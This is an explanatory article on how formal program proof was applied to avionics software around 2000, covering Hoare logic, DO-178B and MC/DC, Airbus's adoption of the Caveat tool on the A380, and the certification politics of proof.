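# Formal program verification in avionics around 2000, and what it shows about the adoption of proof methods

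## What is a program proof, and how was aircraft software approved around 2000?

Formal verification means using mathematics to show that a program or design has a stated property in every case the analysis covers. One kind is program proof, a logical deduction that a piece of code meets a written specification. A tester runs the code on chosen inputs and compares each answer with the expected one, while someone proving the code reasons from its text about every input at once, without running it.

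The idea of program proof is nearly as old as the programmable computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it from a 1949 paper by Alan Turing through Robert Floyd's work of 1967 to a 1969 article by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled that he had expected no widespread industrial use before he retired, which he did in 1999. That year, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999), in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, reported proofs about C code from aircraft computers. Randimbivololona and Souyris worked for the aircraft maker Aérospatiale Matra Airbus in Toulouse and wanted to cut the cost of testing. Much of that cost came from meeting DO-178B, the 1992 guidance that aviation authorities used to approve software in civil aircraft.

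### Proof by calculation

A specification for program proof consists of a precondition, which states what must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which states what must then hold when it finishes. Hoare's 1969 article *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* uses the notation P {Q} R, meaning that if P holds when program Q starts, R holds once Q has finished.

He then gave a rule for each way of building a program. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition, replacing each occurrence of the variable with the assigned expression to get the condition that must hold beforehand. If x ≤ 10 has to hold after the statement `x = x + 1`, then x + 1 ≤ 10 had to hold before it, so x was at most 9. For statements in sequence, the condition that the first one establishes must be the condition that the second one needs.

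Hoare's rules work with any precondition that guarantees the postcondition. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1975) instead used the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the inputs that guarantees the postcondition. He showed how to compute it from the program text, working backwards from the last statement. For an if-statement, the test that leads into each branch has to imply that branch's weakest precondition.

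A small example shows all the machinery. Suppose a function receives a control command x, a whole number, and must pass on a command y that never exceeds 10:

```
if (x > 10)
    y = 10;
else
    y = x;
```

The postcondition y ≤ 10 is too weak on its own, because a function that always sent 0 would satisfy it. A better one requires that y ≤ 10, that y ≤ x, and that either y = x or y = 10. The proof then works backwards from this postcondition.

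- In the branch `y = 10`, put 10 for y. The postcondition becomes 10 ≤ 10, and 10 ≤ x, and either 10 = x or 10 = 10. Everything there is trivially true except x ≥ 10.
- In the branch `y = x`, put x for y. This time everything drops out except x ≤ 10.
- For the whole statement, x > 10 must imply x ≥ 10, and x ≤ 10 must imply x ≤ 10.

Both implications always hold, so the weakest precondition is "true" and the limiter is correct for every x. The last step is to prove that the stated precondition implies the weakest one. This implication is called a verification condition.

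If the programmer mistypes the test as `x > 11`, the else-branch runs whenever x ≤ 11, so the second implication becomes "x ≤ 11 implies x ≤ 10". This is false for exactly one whole number, 11. The calculation ends with the condition x ≠ 11, which cannot be simplified to "true" and identifies the input that triggers the bug. A tester who tried only 5, 10 and 20 would have missed the bug because the program gives the right answer for all three.

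*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes how tools automate this in two steps. The tools compute the conditions fully automatically, then prove them, usually with some help from a person. Caveat, the French tool that Airbus adopted, reports either "Verified" or "Failed", and after a failure it displays the condition it could not prove. A failure can mean either that the code is wrong or that it is right but the prover is too weak to prove it, and an engineer has to work out which.

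An engineer can also easily make the faulty limiter pass by adding the precondition x ≤ 10. The proof is then valid, but somebody has to show that every caller respects the condition. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list this dependence on assumptions among the differences from testing. The assumptions are typically about things like the range of values a sensor can deliver, and the engineers must know and justify every one.

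Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many times the body will run. Hoare's answer was the loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass leaves true. His own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r = x;  q = 0;
while (y <= r) { r = r - y;  q = q + 1; }
```

The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides 17 by 5, (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and the equation holds each time. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

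Hoare pointed out that his notation only covers what is true if the program finishes. He proved this program with no precondition, yet the loop runs forever if y is 0. Dijkstra's version requires the program to finish, so for loops he also required a whole number that decreases on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Here r works if y is greater than 0, which reveals the missing precondition. Many practical tools went back to proving only the weaker property. Caveat's weakest precondition guarantees the postcondition if the code terminates, and termination needs a separate argument.

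Dijkstra thought that finding a loop's invariant took invention, while handling an if-statement was close to routine. Randimbivololona and colleagues observed that loops in avionics software are very simple, such as filling or searching an array, which is one reason avionics was a promising place to start. The industry's coding rules also already excluded function pointers and recursive calls, which their tool could not handle.

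### Three strengths of claim

People use the word "verified" for claims of very different strength, and much of the confusion about proved software comes from mixing them up.

Flow analysis is the weakest. It automatically checks which variables a program sets and reads, and which of them influence which others. If the programmer of the limiter had forgotten the else-branch, y would have no value whenever x ≤ 10, and flow analysis would detect that. It would also detect if y depended on a variable it shouldn't. But it would find no error in the version with `x > 11`, because y gets a value on every path and depends on x, as it should.

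A stronger claim is the absence of run-time errors, meaning that the program never overflows, divides by zero or reads outside an array. Suppose the limit came from a table of four entries and some unusual flight mode made the program look up a fifth. Flow analysis would miss this error, but a check for run-time errors would catch it. Nobody has to write a specification for this property, because the rules of the programming language supply one. For the same reason, a program can be free of run-time errors and still do the wrong thing, as the `x > 11` limiter does when it sends out an 11.

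Only a proof of functional correctness, against a specification like the three-part postcondition above, rules out that fault. Such a proof does not necessarily establish the other two claims, however. Hoare noted that a computer may treat the sum "largest number plus one" as an error, leave it at the largest number, or wrap round to 0, and that a proof holds only on machines that handle the sum as its axioms assume. Souyris and colleagues point out that undefined behaviour can invalidate a functional proof, so if the proof tool does not check for it, someone has to rule it out by other means.

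Even a proof that a program meets its specification and has no run-time errors can miss unwanted behavior that the specification doesn't rule out. The limiter passes a command of −500 unchanged, and the proof still succeeds because the postcondition sets no lower limit. Hoare conceded in 2009 that verification gives no protection against errors in the specification.

The proof concerns source code, but the aircraft runs the object code that a compiler produces from it, and a compiler bug could break a property that held in the source. Preconditions and postconditions of this kind also don't cover timing, and a correct command that arrives late may be as bad as a wrong one. Nor does the proof cover the hardware. In 1969 Hoare imagined program, compiler and circuits all proved correct, with confidence then limited only by the reliability of the electronics, but Airbus was far from achieving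 this. According to Souyris and colleagues, a new aircraft usually meant new flight-control software on new computers, both developed almost from scratch, and tests of the software regularly revealed defects in the computers. That is a reason to keep many tests even where proofs could replace them.

### Levels and requirements under DO-178B

RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European aviation standards bodies, jointly issued DO-178B in December 1992. It was the main route to approval, though developers could in principle satisfy the authorities another way. Under the standard, companies choose their own development methods but must show that they have met set objectives. The number of objectives depends on the worst outcome a software failure could cause. *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) reproduces the standard's five levels and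 adds the failure probabilities from the airworthiness regulations. The coverage rules in the last column come from NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Probability per flight hour | Code coverage required of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: no continued safe flight and landing | below 10⁻⁹ | statement, decision, MC/DC |
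| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, possibly a few deaths | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | statement, decision |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | above 10⁻⁵ | none |
| E | No effect on operation or crew workload | no figure | none |

One avionics unit can hold software of several levels. Kesseler and van de Sluis worked at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR on a module that took about 100 flight parameters from 10 sensors and passed them to the cockpit displays. Its code for pitch, roll and heading was Level A, while its code for the flight plan was Level D.

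The probabilities apply to failures of aircraft systems, and nobody could measure them for a program. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software. The level therefore sets how much checking the developers must do, on the theory that more checking leaves fewer faults. This argument is indirect, because Level A approval means that a team properly carried out a long list of activities, not that it demonstrated a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

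Developers derive high-level requirements for the software from the requirements for the whole system. They then derive a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for programmers to write source code directly from them. A compiler turns the source code into object code, which the team loads into the target computer, the one that will fly. For example, "The elevator command shall stay within its limit" might be a high-level requirement, and the limiter's three-part postcondition, written in English, might be a low-level one. Souyris and colleagues report that the low-level requirements at Airbus matched the modules and functions of the C code one to one. This happened to suit anyone hoping to prove functions individually.

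At each link in the chain, someone has to check that the lower item complies with the one above and that every part of it traces back to something there. DO-178B recognises three ways to do this. A review is a person's qualitative judgement of the material. An analysis is a more detailed examination that someone else could repeat with the same result. A test executes the program. Reviews and analyses were used to check the requirements, architecture and source code, while the object code had to pass tests. Testers had to derive every test from a requirement and try abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

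### How MC/DC measures the tests

Tests derived from requirements may never exercise code that no requirement mentions. To check for this, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code was exercised, after running the requirements-based tests. Extra tests written by looking at the code do not count, because a tester who takes expected answers from the code will tend to confirm whatever the code does.

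The crudest measure, statement coverage, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. A decision is an expression that combines conditions, each a single true-or-false item. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome.

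Take the decision "A and (B or C)". Suppose it controls a thrust reverser, which may open only if the aircraft is on the ground (A) and at least one of two pilots has pulled a lever (B or C). Three conditions have eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
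| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. In each pair, the outcome changes too. Tests 1 and 2 alone would be enough for decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the levers and written just "A".

MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. The saving hardly matters for small decisions. In the counts Hayhurst and colleagues give from five Level A units on two aircraft models of the mid-1990s, about four in five logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while 37 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

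With only four tests, some faults go undetected. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" in place of "B or C". All four tests above would still pass, but the reverser would stay shut when both pilots pull their levers. A sensible tester would probably try that case anyway, because the requirement suggests it, but MC/DC does not require it. A proof of the decision against its specification would cover all eight rows.

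Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong number, as the mistyped limiter shows. MC/DC treats `x > 11` as one condition and requires only one test on each side, say 5 and 20, which would not reveal the fault. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at the boundary, just below it and just above it. Tests with 9, 10 and 11 would reveal the fault.

### Why verification cost so much

Souyris and colleagues call verification the heaviest task in developing avionics software. Moy and Ledinot report that projects could spend up to seven times as much on it as on all other development activities combined.

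Much of the criticism concerned modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, cites a 1999 survey in which more than 75 per cent of respondents found the requirement difficult to meet and 74 per cent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, by Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), describes the survey. Its 300 respondents all came from companies in the United States, the sample was not random, and industry complaints about the approval process had prompted the survey. The results are opinions from people who had to pay for the work. However, a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen also cite, found that MC/DC was expensive but not much more so than weaker coverage, and that the extra tests revealed important errors.

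A less disputable drawback of testing was that it needed special equipment. At Aérospatiale, engineers ran unit tests, which check one module at a time, on a machine that could execute the same binary code as the aircraft's own computer. Because the on-board computers were purpose-built, the test equipment was too. For each property, an engineer had to devise test cases, write a test program, debug it if necessary, run it with the code under test, and study the results.

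The NLR team planned to run every module test on the target twice. To measure coverage, they needed instrumented code, which has extra instructions that record what has run. Since those instructions alter the program, they then had to repeat the tests on the plain version and check that the results agreed.

Changing requirements made all this harder. The NLR team's customer was still settling the design of the aircraft, and the team absorbed around 150 changes to the system requirements while writing the software. It delivered four pre-releases that were useful to the pilots trying them, but verification could not keep pace. Kesseler and van de Sluis wrote their account in January 1998, when all of the formal verification and MC/DC testing was still to be done, and they expected costly rework. Their main lesson was that checking had to become cheap to repeat, which to them meant using automatic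 analysis tools wherever possible.

Safety was a weaker selling point for program proof than an outsider might expect. Moy and Ledinot note that between 1992 and 2013 nobody attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. That does not show the software was free of such faults, and it excludes accidents where the requirements were wrong. But program proof guards against faulty implementation, so its advocates had no fatal accidents of that kind to cite. Hoare came to think that accidents would not have persuaded anyone anyway. He wrote that after a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers' first response was to test harder. He thought lower cost was a far more effective incentive than fear.

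In the Toulouse engineers' view, a proof needs no target computer, no test program and no second run on uninstrumented code, and it can be redone at a desk when requirements change. One of the conditions Randimbivololona and colleagues set for any proof tool was early payback, by which they meant that proof must replace the most tedious and expensive phases of testing rather than add to them.

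## How did Airbus replace some unit tests with proofs?

The tool had to meet four conditions, one of which was to bring benefits early. It also had to prove real avionics C code, because proofs of simplified programs would not verify the software that flew. Ordinary developers had to be able to learn and use it without the help of a team of proof specialists. Finally, it had to fit into the existing verification process without disrupting it. *Deploying formal methods* (Randimbivololona, 2004) added that a tool for whole programs must handle at least 100,000 lines, and that a tool for single functions must accept each function exactly as the programmer wrote it.

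Aérospatiale chose Caveat, a tool made by the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission. The 1999 paper had six authors, four from the CEA and two from Aérospatiale, so the published evidence on the trial comes from the toolmaker and its customer.

The team had two uses in mind for proof. It could replace unit tests of single functions, and it could establish safety properties that involve several modules, for example that a dangerous combination of outputs never occurs. Souyris and colleagues listed only the first among the techniques in use at Airbus ten years later.

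### How Caveat works

When an engineer loads a set of C files, Caveat first runs an automatic flow analysis. For each function, it lists the inputs and outputs, including any global variables the function reads or writes, and works out which outputs depend on which inputs. It also builds the call graph and flags uninitialised variables and dead branches.

The engineer then adds properties in Caveat's language, which is first-order logic (statements built from "and", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists") with extra operators for C's arrays, pointers and structures. `Pre` marks a precondition, `Post` a postcondition, and `Assert` a condition that must hold at a labelled point inside the function. Randimbivololona's example from 2004 is the function `find`, which looks for an element in an array. Its precondition is "true", and its postcondition requires the result to be 1 if some position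 in the array holds the element and 0 if none does.

Caveat computes the weakest precondition from the postcondition, working back through the instructions as in the limiter example. The formulas can grow quickly, since each if-statement may need two copies of the condition that follows it, so Caveat simplifies them as it goes. Randimbivololona and colleagues describe a simplifier with about 2,000 rewriting rules, each of which replaces an expression with an equivalent one of a different shape. For example, a rule might turn "P and true" into "P". Some rules also call small C procedures to do rewritings that a fixed pattern can't express.

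Whatever remains goes to an automatic prover. It splits the goal into smaller goals according to the goal's form, so that "A and B" becomes two separate tasks. When it can't split a goal further, it tries to derive that goal from hypotheses. Some of these are general axioms, and others come from the program, such as the function's precondition or the postconditions of the functions it calls. The designers did not want the prover to stop and wait for the user to choose a strategy, because that takes specialist skill. As a result, the prover sometimes fails to prove a formula that is true.

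When a proof fails and the code may be wrong, Caveat can compute a condition under which the inputs would break the property, then solve it for actual values. For the mistyped limiter, the value would be 11. The engineer can then run the function on those values and see it fail.

If the code looks right and the prover seems too weak, the engineer can use the interactive predicate transformer to rework the leftover formula by naming repeated pieces, splitting it into cases, or rearranging it as alternatives joined by "or", where proving any one is enough. The engineer chooses the steps, but Caveat controls each transformation, so the proof does not rely on the engineer to carry them out correctly.

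Engineers could state one property, run Caveat and see which missing fact had blocked the proof, without first describing the whole program. Caveat needed no invariant for a loop that did not change the variables in the property. It also recorded which properties depended on which others, so engineers could see what to redo after a change, and it could replay recorded commands as a batch. The Dutch team at NLR had wished for this kind of easy repetition when its customer kept changing the requirements.

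Besides function pointers and recursive calls, the 1999 version could not handle aliasing, which means two names for the same place in memory. Baudin, Delmas and colleagues, in *Proving Temporal Properties at Code Level for Basic Operators of Control/Command Programs*, use Caveat on a C version of Hoare's division program that writes its results through two pointers, q for the quotient and r for the remainder:

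```
*q = 0;  *r = a;
while (*r >= b) { *q = *q + 1;  *r = *r - b; }
```

If a caller passes the same address for both pointers, the two results overwrite each other. Dividing 17 by 5 then leaves 1 in the shared location, when the quotient should be 3 and the remainder 2. A proof that assumes separate locations does not cover such a call.

According to Randimbivololona and colleagues, the coding rules for critical software in aviation and nuclear power already restricted aliasing. Someone still had to check that the code followed those restrictions, and Airbus long did this by manual review.

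### Three trials in 1999

Embedded-software developers carried out all the trials, sometimes with help from proof specialists. They chose three pieces of code, each of a type common throughout avionics.

The first was a sheet of Boolean logic with 32 inputs and 10 outputs. Its specification, in a graphical language called SAO, had about 70 symbols. Some were "and" and "or" gates, and others had memory, such as flip-flops, which hold a value until reset, and confirmations, which pass on a signal only after it has lasted for a set time. The team wanted to prove that at any time at least one output was set. It wrote this in Caveat's language as ten short conditions joined by "or", and the tool returned "Verified".

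Thirty-two Boolean inputs have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Testing them all at 100 a second would take about 16 months. Even that would not be exhaustive, because the flip-flops and confirmations make the outputs depend on earlier inputs too.

No test team would have attempted this, though, because DO-178B required far fewer cases. Randimbivololona and colleagues call the sheet very expensive to test but don't report how many hours either method took. The property is also weak, since code that kept the first output permanently set would satisfy it. Proving it is useful if an all-zero output is dangerous, but the proof could not have replaced the functional tests of the sheet.

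The second trial came closer to replacing unit tests with proofs. One on-board computer could load new applications from a floppy disk, and a single C function checked the description of each file before loading it. The team drew 20 properties from the requirements. Nineteen described conditions for stopping, such as a file name longer than 49 characters, or a priority outside the range 105 to 200 for a certain type of application. The last was that loading could continue if every check succeeded. This property was important because a function that refused every file would satisfy the other nineteen.

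Caveat verified all 20. The team put the time saved over unit testing at around 20 per cent for code of this type, which is mostly a chain of if-statements. They expected about the same gain on "a quite large part" of an avionics product because many avionics functions looked similar, but they were extrapolating from one function. They did not publish the hours behind the percentage or say whether it included the time spent translating the requirements into logic.

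The team's third trial used a function that read a hardware status register and converted some of its bits into a number. The French variable names suggest that this number classified start-ups after a power cut. The function compared the new number with a stored one and had to keep the greater, which set priorities among the actions that followed. The property to prove was that if the stored number was the smallest possible and the new one was not, the result must not be the smallest possible either.

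The difficulty was writing "the new one is not the smallest" as a formula, because four bits of the register select one of 16 table entries and other bits also affect the outcome. The team therefore placed an `Assert` just after the code chose the table entry, requiring that the entry differ from 17, the smallest value. Caveat worked backwards from there to derive the condition on the register's bits, which was more than thirty lines of nested if-then-else. The team put this formula into the postcondition, and Caveat proved it.

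This saved equipment, since engineers normally checked such code on the real hardware when they integrated the modules. But it also introduced a weakness that the paper does not discuss, because Caveat computed that part of the specification from the code itself. If the programmer had read the wrong bit of the register, the formula would have contained the same error and the proof would still have succeeded. So the proof checks the comparison with the stored number but not the decoding of the register. A test has the same weakness if the tester takes the expected results from the code. Caveat also couldn't read constant tables at the time, so the engineers supplied the 16 table values as a precondition. If they had mistyped a value, the proof would have applied to a different table.

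Across the three trials, Caveat verified all 22 properties that the paper reports. This is encouraging for the kind of code involved, but it doesn't show how long an engineer needs when a proof fails and the cause is unclear. Handling those failures would require most of the skill and account for much of the cost. The team named better prover automation as the main improvement needed.

Randimbivololona and colleagues also concluded that one week's training was enough for a "standard" software engineer to perform proofs with Caveat. They don't report how many engineers took the training or how well those engineers did afterwards without a specialist's help. A week seems plausible for a chain of if-statements like the upload checks, but the register function, with its machine-generated formula, looks harder for a newcomer.

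### From trial to production

Published dates for Caveat's adoption differ because they mark different steps in one sequence. Randimbivololona dates the start of the research to 1996 and the transfer to the A380 airliner project to 2001. Souyris and colleagues also date the transfer of tools from 2001, and Caveat's use in development from 2002. According to Randimbivololona, it became part of the normal verification workbench in 2003.

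The outlying dates come from *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017), a slide presentation that gives 2005 for Caveat at Airbus in one place and 2008 for its production use on the A380 in another. The accounts written nearer the time are more reliable, because the presentation was written years later and is inconsistent.

Airbus called the new activity unit proof, after the unit testing it replaced. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, wrote that the company had "quietly introduced" formal methods this way. Only the design phase and the verification of single functions changed in the development cycle.

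The biggest change came in detailed design, before coding began. An engineer now wrote the low-level requirements of each function as preconditions and postconditions in Caveat's language, rather than in English or pseudo-code. The engineer also specified which data should flow into and out of the function. A programmer then wrote the C code as usual.

In the proof stage that followed, as Moy and Ledinot describe it, an engineer set up the proof environment and the tool extracted the actual data and control flows from the code. The engineer compared these with the flows in the design, which could reveal a function that read a variable the design didn't allow it to read. The tool then tried to prove each property, and the engineer analysed the results. Because Airbus built the proof tool into its process-management software, a maintenance team could rerun the whole stage automatically after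 a change.

Airbus verified each function separately, replacing any functions it called with stubs, which have the same interface as the real functions but none of their code. In the upload trial, for example, the property about file names refers to the value returned by `strlen`, the C function that measures the length of a text. The proof covers every value `strlen` might return, but does not show whether `strlen` counts correctly.

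The properties together had to describe everything the function should do. Caveat could help by proving that the cases in a specification covered all possible inputs and did not overlap. A person still had to check that each case fixed the value of every output. It is easy to miss a case that doesn't, as the division function in Baudin and colleagues' paper shows. Its two postconditions are that r is less than b and that a = b × q + r. When a is 17 and b is 5, a quotient of 4 and a remainder of −3 satisfy both. The function in the paper doesn't return that answer, but a function that did could still satisfy both postconditions.

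DO-178B called for tests at this stage, so Airbus had to persuade the certification authorities to accept proofs instead. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas et al., 2012) reports that Airbus obtained certification credit for formal methods on the A380, meaning that the authorities accepted them as satisfying a required objective.

### What unit proof misses

Souyris and colleagues describe a kind of fault that unit proof cannot find, called a design bug, in which one function calls another based on a misunderstanding of what it does. Suppose `find` returns 0 when the element is absent, but a designer thinks 0 is the element's position and therefore specifies that the calling function should use entry 0 when `find` returns 0. The programmer codes both functions as specified and Caveat proves both, yet the program uses the wrong entry.

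A unit test that replaced `find` with a stub would also miss this, so Airbus lost nothing here by switching to proof. Airbus kept its integration tests, which run the real functions together and can reveal the misunderstanding.

Airbus also planned to introduce integration proof, in which engineers would prove a function together with everything it calls. If `f` calls `g`, `h` and `i`, unit proof establishes a separate result for each of the four functions, while integration proof would show that `f` meets its requirements given what the other three actually do. Airbus did not plan to prove whole programs this way, because larger pieces of code need more human help to prove and the company wanted to keep most proofs automatic. Designers would have to divide the software into groups of functions small enough to keep them so.

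In 2009 integration proof was still a research project. In 2013, according to Moy and Ledinot, Airbus still verified integration by testing. High-level requirements remained informal, so there was no formal statement of what a group of functions should achieve together.

Run-time errors were outside the proofs as well. Correnson and Souyris list their absence among the assumptions under which Airbus used Caveat. Another example from Baudin and colleagues shows why the assumption matters. They proved a confirmation block, like the ones in the 1999 logic sheet, whose output must be on exactly when its input is on and has been on for the last E2 ticks of the program's clock. Stripped down, the code is:

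```
if (input) count = count + 1;
else count = 0;
output = (count > E2);
```

The requirement concerns the history of the input, but each call of the code reads only the present input and the counter. Caveat could not infer the connection between the counter and the input's history by itself, so the engineers supplied the invariant that `count` always equals the number of consecutive ticks for which the input has been on. This holds at the start, when both numbers are zero. Each tick preserves it, because both numbers go up by one if the input is on and return to zero if it is off. With this invariant, Caveat could prove the output correct at every tick, however long the program ran.

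That isn't quite true on a real computer. An ordinary 32-bit integer in C can't exceed 2,147,483,647. At 100 ticks a second, an input that stayed on would push the counter past this limit after about 248 days. On most machines the counter would jump to a large negative number and the output would go off. No flight lasts that long, but the block is safe only because somebody restarts the computer in time, which the proof doesn't cover. Baudin and colleagues therefore wanted a separate proof that the complete program had no run-time errors, for which Airbus was trying out another tool, Astrée.

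Caveat's most serious restriction for a maker of flight controls was in arithmetic. Baudin and colleagues report that it had very limited support for floating-point numbers, which computers usually use to handle fractions, and could not produce sound proofs about numerical operations. It proved blocks made of Boolean and integer operations automatically, and blocks with memory, such as the confirmation block, with some help. It could not handle divisions, square roots or digital filters, which are common in control software.

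### How much code Airbus proved

The software chosen on the A380, which Randimbivololona identifies as the self-test subsystem of the FCGU, fits these limits. Ladier (2008), in *La certification, ou comment faire confiance au logiciel pour l'avionique critique*, expands the acronym as Flight Control and Guidance Unit and shows that six of these units make up the aircraft's three primary flight-control computers.

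So the proved code ran inside the most critical computers on board, but it checked the hardware rather than calculating how far to move the rudder. Correnson and Souyris later used 16 Airbus modules to compare Caveat with its intended successor. Judging by their file names, these included a test of memory chips, a test of switches, tests of network resources, some drivers and initialisation code. Code of this kind mostly handles bits and whole numbers, much like the register function of 1999.

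Airbus verified 30,000 lines of code with Caveat instead of traditional unit testing, according to Baudin and colleagues. Randimbivololona puts the FCGU flight-control program at more than 120,000 lines. If the 30,000 lines belong to that program, as seems likely, Airbus proved at most a quarter of it.

The share of all the software on the aircraft is harder to estimate. Wiels and colleagues mention more than 100 million lines for the A380's avionics, but their chart measures software in megabytes, so they may have confused the two. The 1999 paper already allowed for up to 500,000 lines in a single avionics product, so 30,000 lines can only have been a small part of the total.

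Within that part, proof became largely routine. By 2010 Airbus had added a newer automatic prover called Alt-Ergo, and according to Correnson and Souyris, 96 per cent of the proofs were completed automatically. For the rest, engineers recorded their manual steps so that the tool could replay them. Airbus also extended unit proof to parts of the software of the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner.

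Whether unit proof saved money is less certain. Duprat and colleagues called it competitive "for a certain category of software". Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included an Airbus certification expert, wrote that it took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. They counted the extra work of checking that the compiler had preserved the proved properties in the object code as part of that effort. They published no Airbus figures, so the 20 per cent from a single function in 1999 is still the most specific number available.

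Airbus engineers were later less positive, writing in *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) that the company had introduced program proof and static analysis "here and there", with limited effect on industrial efficiency. By then verification accounted for about 70 per cent of the cost of developing its avionics software.

Brahmi and colleagues blamed the development process and tools more than the proofs. Most designers still wrote low-level requirements as informal pseudo-code, so a project that wanted proofs had to prepare formal inputs specially. The older test frameworks did not work with formal specifications, and the tools could not easily exchange data. One of the four conditions from 1999 was that proof should fit into the existing process without disrupting it, and this had helped to get Caveat accepted. Nearly twenty years later, they were changing that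 process so that designers would write every function's requirements formally and a project could choose, function by function, whether to prove or to test.

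## How could a proof count towards certification?

Airbus could save money with a proof only if the authorities let it skip the corresponding tests. The rules of the early 1990s gave companies very different reasons to attempt proofs. In civil aviation, DO-178B allowed companies to use proof if they could justify it, while the British Ministry of Defence required proof for safety-critical software.

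### Optional in civil aviation, compulsory in British defence

DO-178B mentioned formal methods briefly, as a possible "alternative method". *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) points out that this left the applicant to convince the certification authority that the method deserved credit. Many of the standard's 66 objectives for Level A also referred explicitly to tests.

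Companies knew beforehand what test evidence the authority would accept, but they had to pay for proofs before they could argue that these were worth as much as tests. If the authority disagreed, they had to pay for the tests too, so proof could be the worse choice even when it cost less than testing.

Some companies complained to RTCA and EUROCAE. Joyce reproduces one complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project and little documentation on how to get a proof accepted for certification. The complaint's writer wanted the standard to explain what to do when a project used formal methods, but not to recommend them.

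The Ministry of Defence's standard, Def Stan 00-55, was more controversial. In April 1989 a member of parliament asked whether it would make formal methods mandatory, and the minister replied that a consultation would settle how far it would require them (Hansard 1989). *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* traces most of the argument over the draft that followed to the central role it gave to formal methods. Formal methods stayed in the standard after the consultation, and the ministry issued an interim version on 5 April 1991. Bradley (1993) wrote in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* that it "mandates the use of formal methods in a large, influential UK industrial sector". Suppliers had to specify the system's behaviour formally and produce proofs about both the specification and the code.

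Peter Amey, an engineer at the British software company Praxis, attended the standard's launch at a government research establishment in Malvern. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004), he recalled industry representatives queuing up to explain that it "wouldn't work, couldn't be made to work and shouldn't ...". He blamed what he called the guru effect, in which managers offered a new method seek advice from their best programmers, who owe their standing to their skill with the old one.

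That may be part of the reason, but the suppliers also had a financial motive to object loudly. Under DO-178B, a company that disliked proof could use testing instead. Under 00-55, it had to pay for proofs or persuade the ministry to change its mind. Amey had an interest too, since Praxis worked with the kind of methods the standard demanded. But Praxis went on to build SHOLIS, a naval helicopter-safety system, under 00-55, so the claim that the standard couldn't be made to work was wrong.

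The Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the interim edition and extended the title from "safety critical" to "safety related" software. The ministry made it obsolete on 29 April 2005, according to Jolliffe (2014) in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, which explains that people expected another standard, 00-56, to supply the guidance on software. The new 00-56 was goal-based, according to Hamilton (2005) in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Suppliers now had to make and justify claims about safety, which gave them more freedom, especially with off-the-shelf components. Their position was roughly that of civil applicants under DO-178B, who could offer a proof but had to argue for its value.

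Jolliffe writes that the promised guidance on software proved elusive and that the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. In December 2014 the ministry reused the number 00-55 for a standard with a different title and approach. The 2021 edition, the MOD's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems*, is intended to be "technology agnostic". Its preferred route is recognised good practice under an open standard, civil where possible, and contractors must propose and justify any alternative. Its scope statement does not single out proof.

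### What a civil applicant had to show

Anyone who wanted credit for a proof under DO-178B faced several difficulties that testers either did not have or had solved long ago.

One requirement was that the tool could be trusted. DO-178B distinguished between development tools, such as code generators, which can put errors into the software that flies, and verification tools, such as provers, which can only fail to find them. Souyris and colleagues explain that to qualify a verification tool, the applicant chose a set of representative cases and checked that the tool gave the expected result on each. Caveat passed, as did two tools that calculate running time and memory use.

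Airbus based its trust in Caveat's prover on testing. Testing a sample of cases cannot show that all of Caveat's roughly 2,000 rewriting rules are correct, and one wrong rule could in principle cause a faulty function to be marked "Verified". DO-178B did not address this risk with any special requirement for proof tools.

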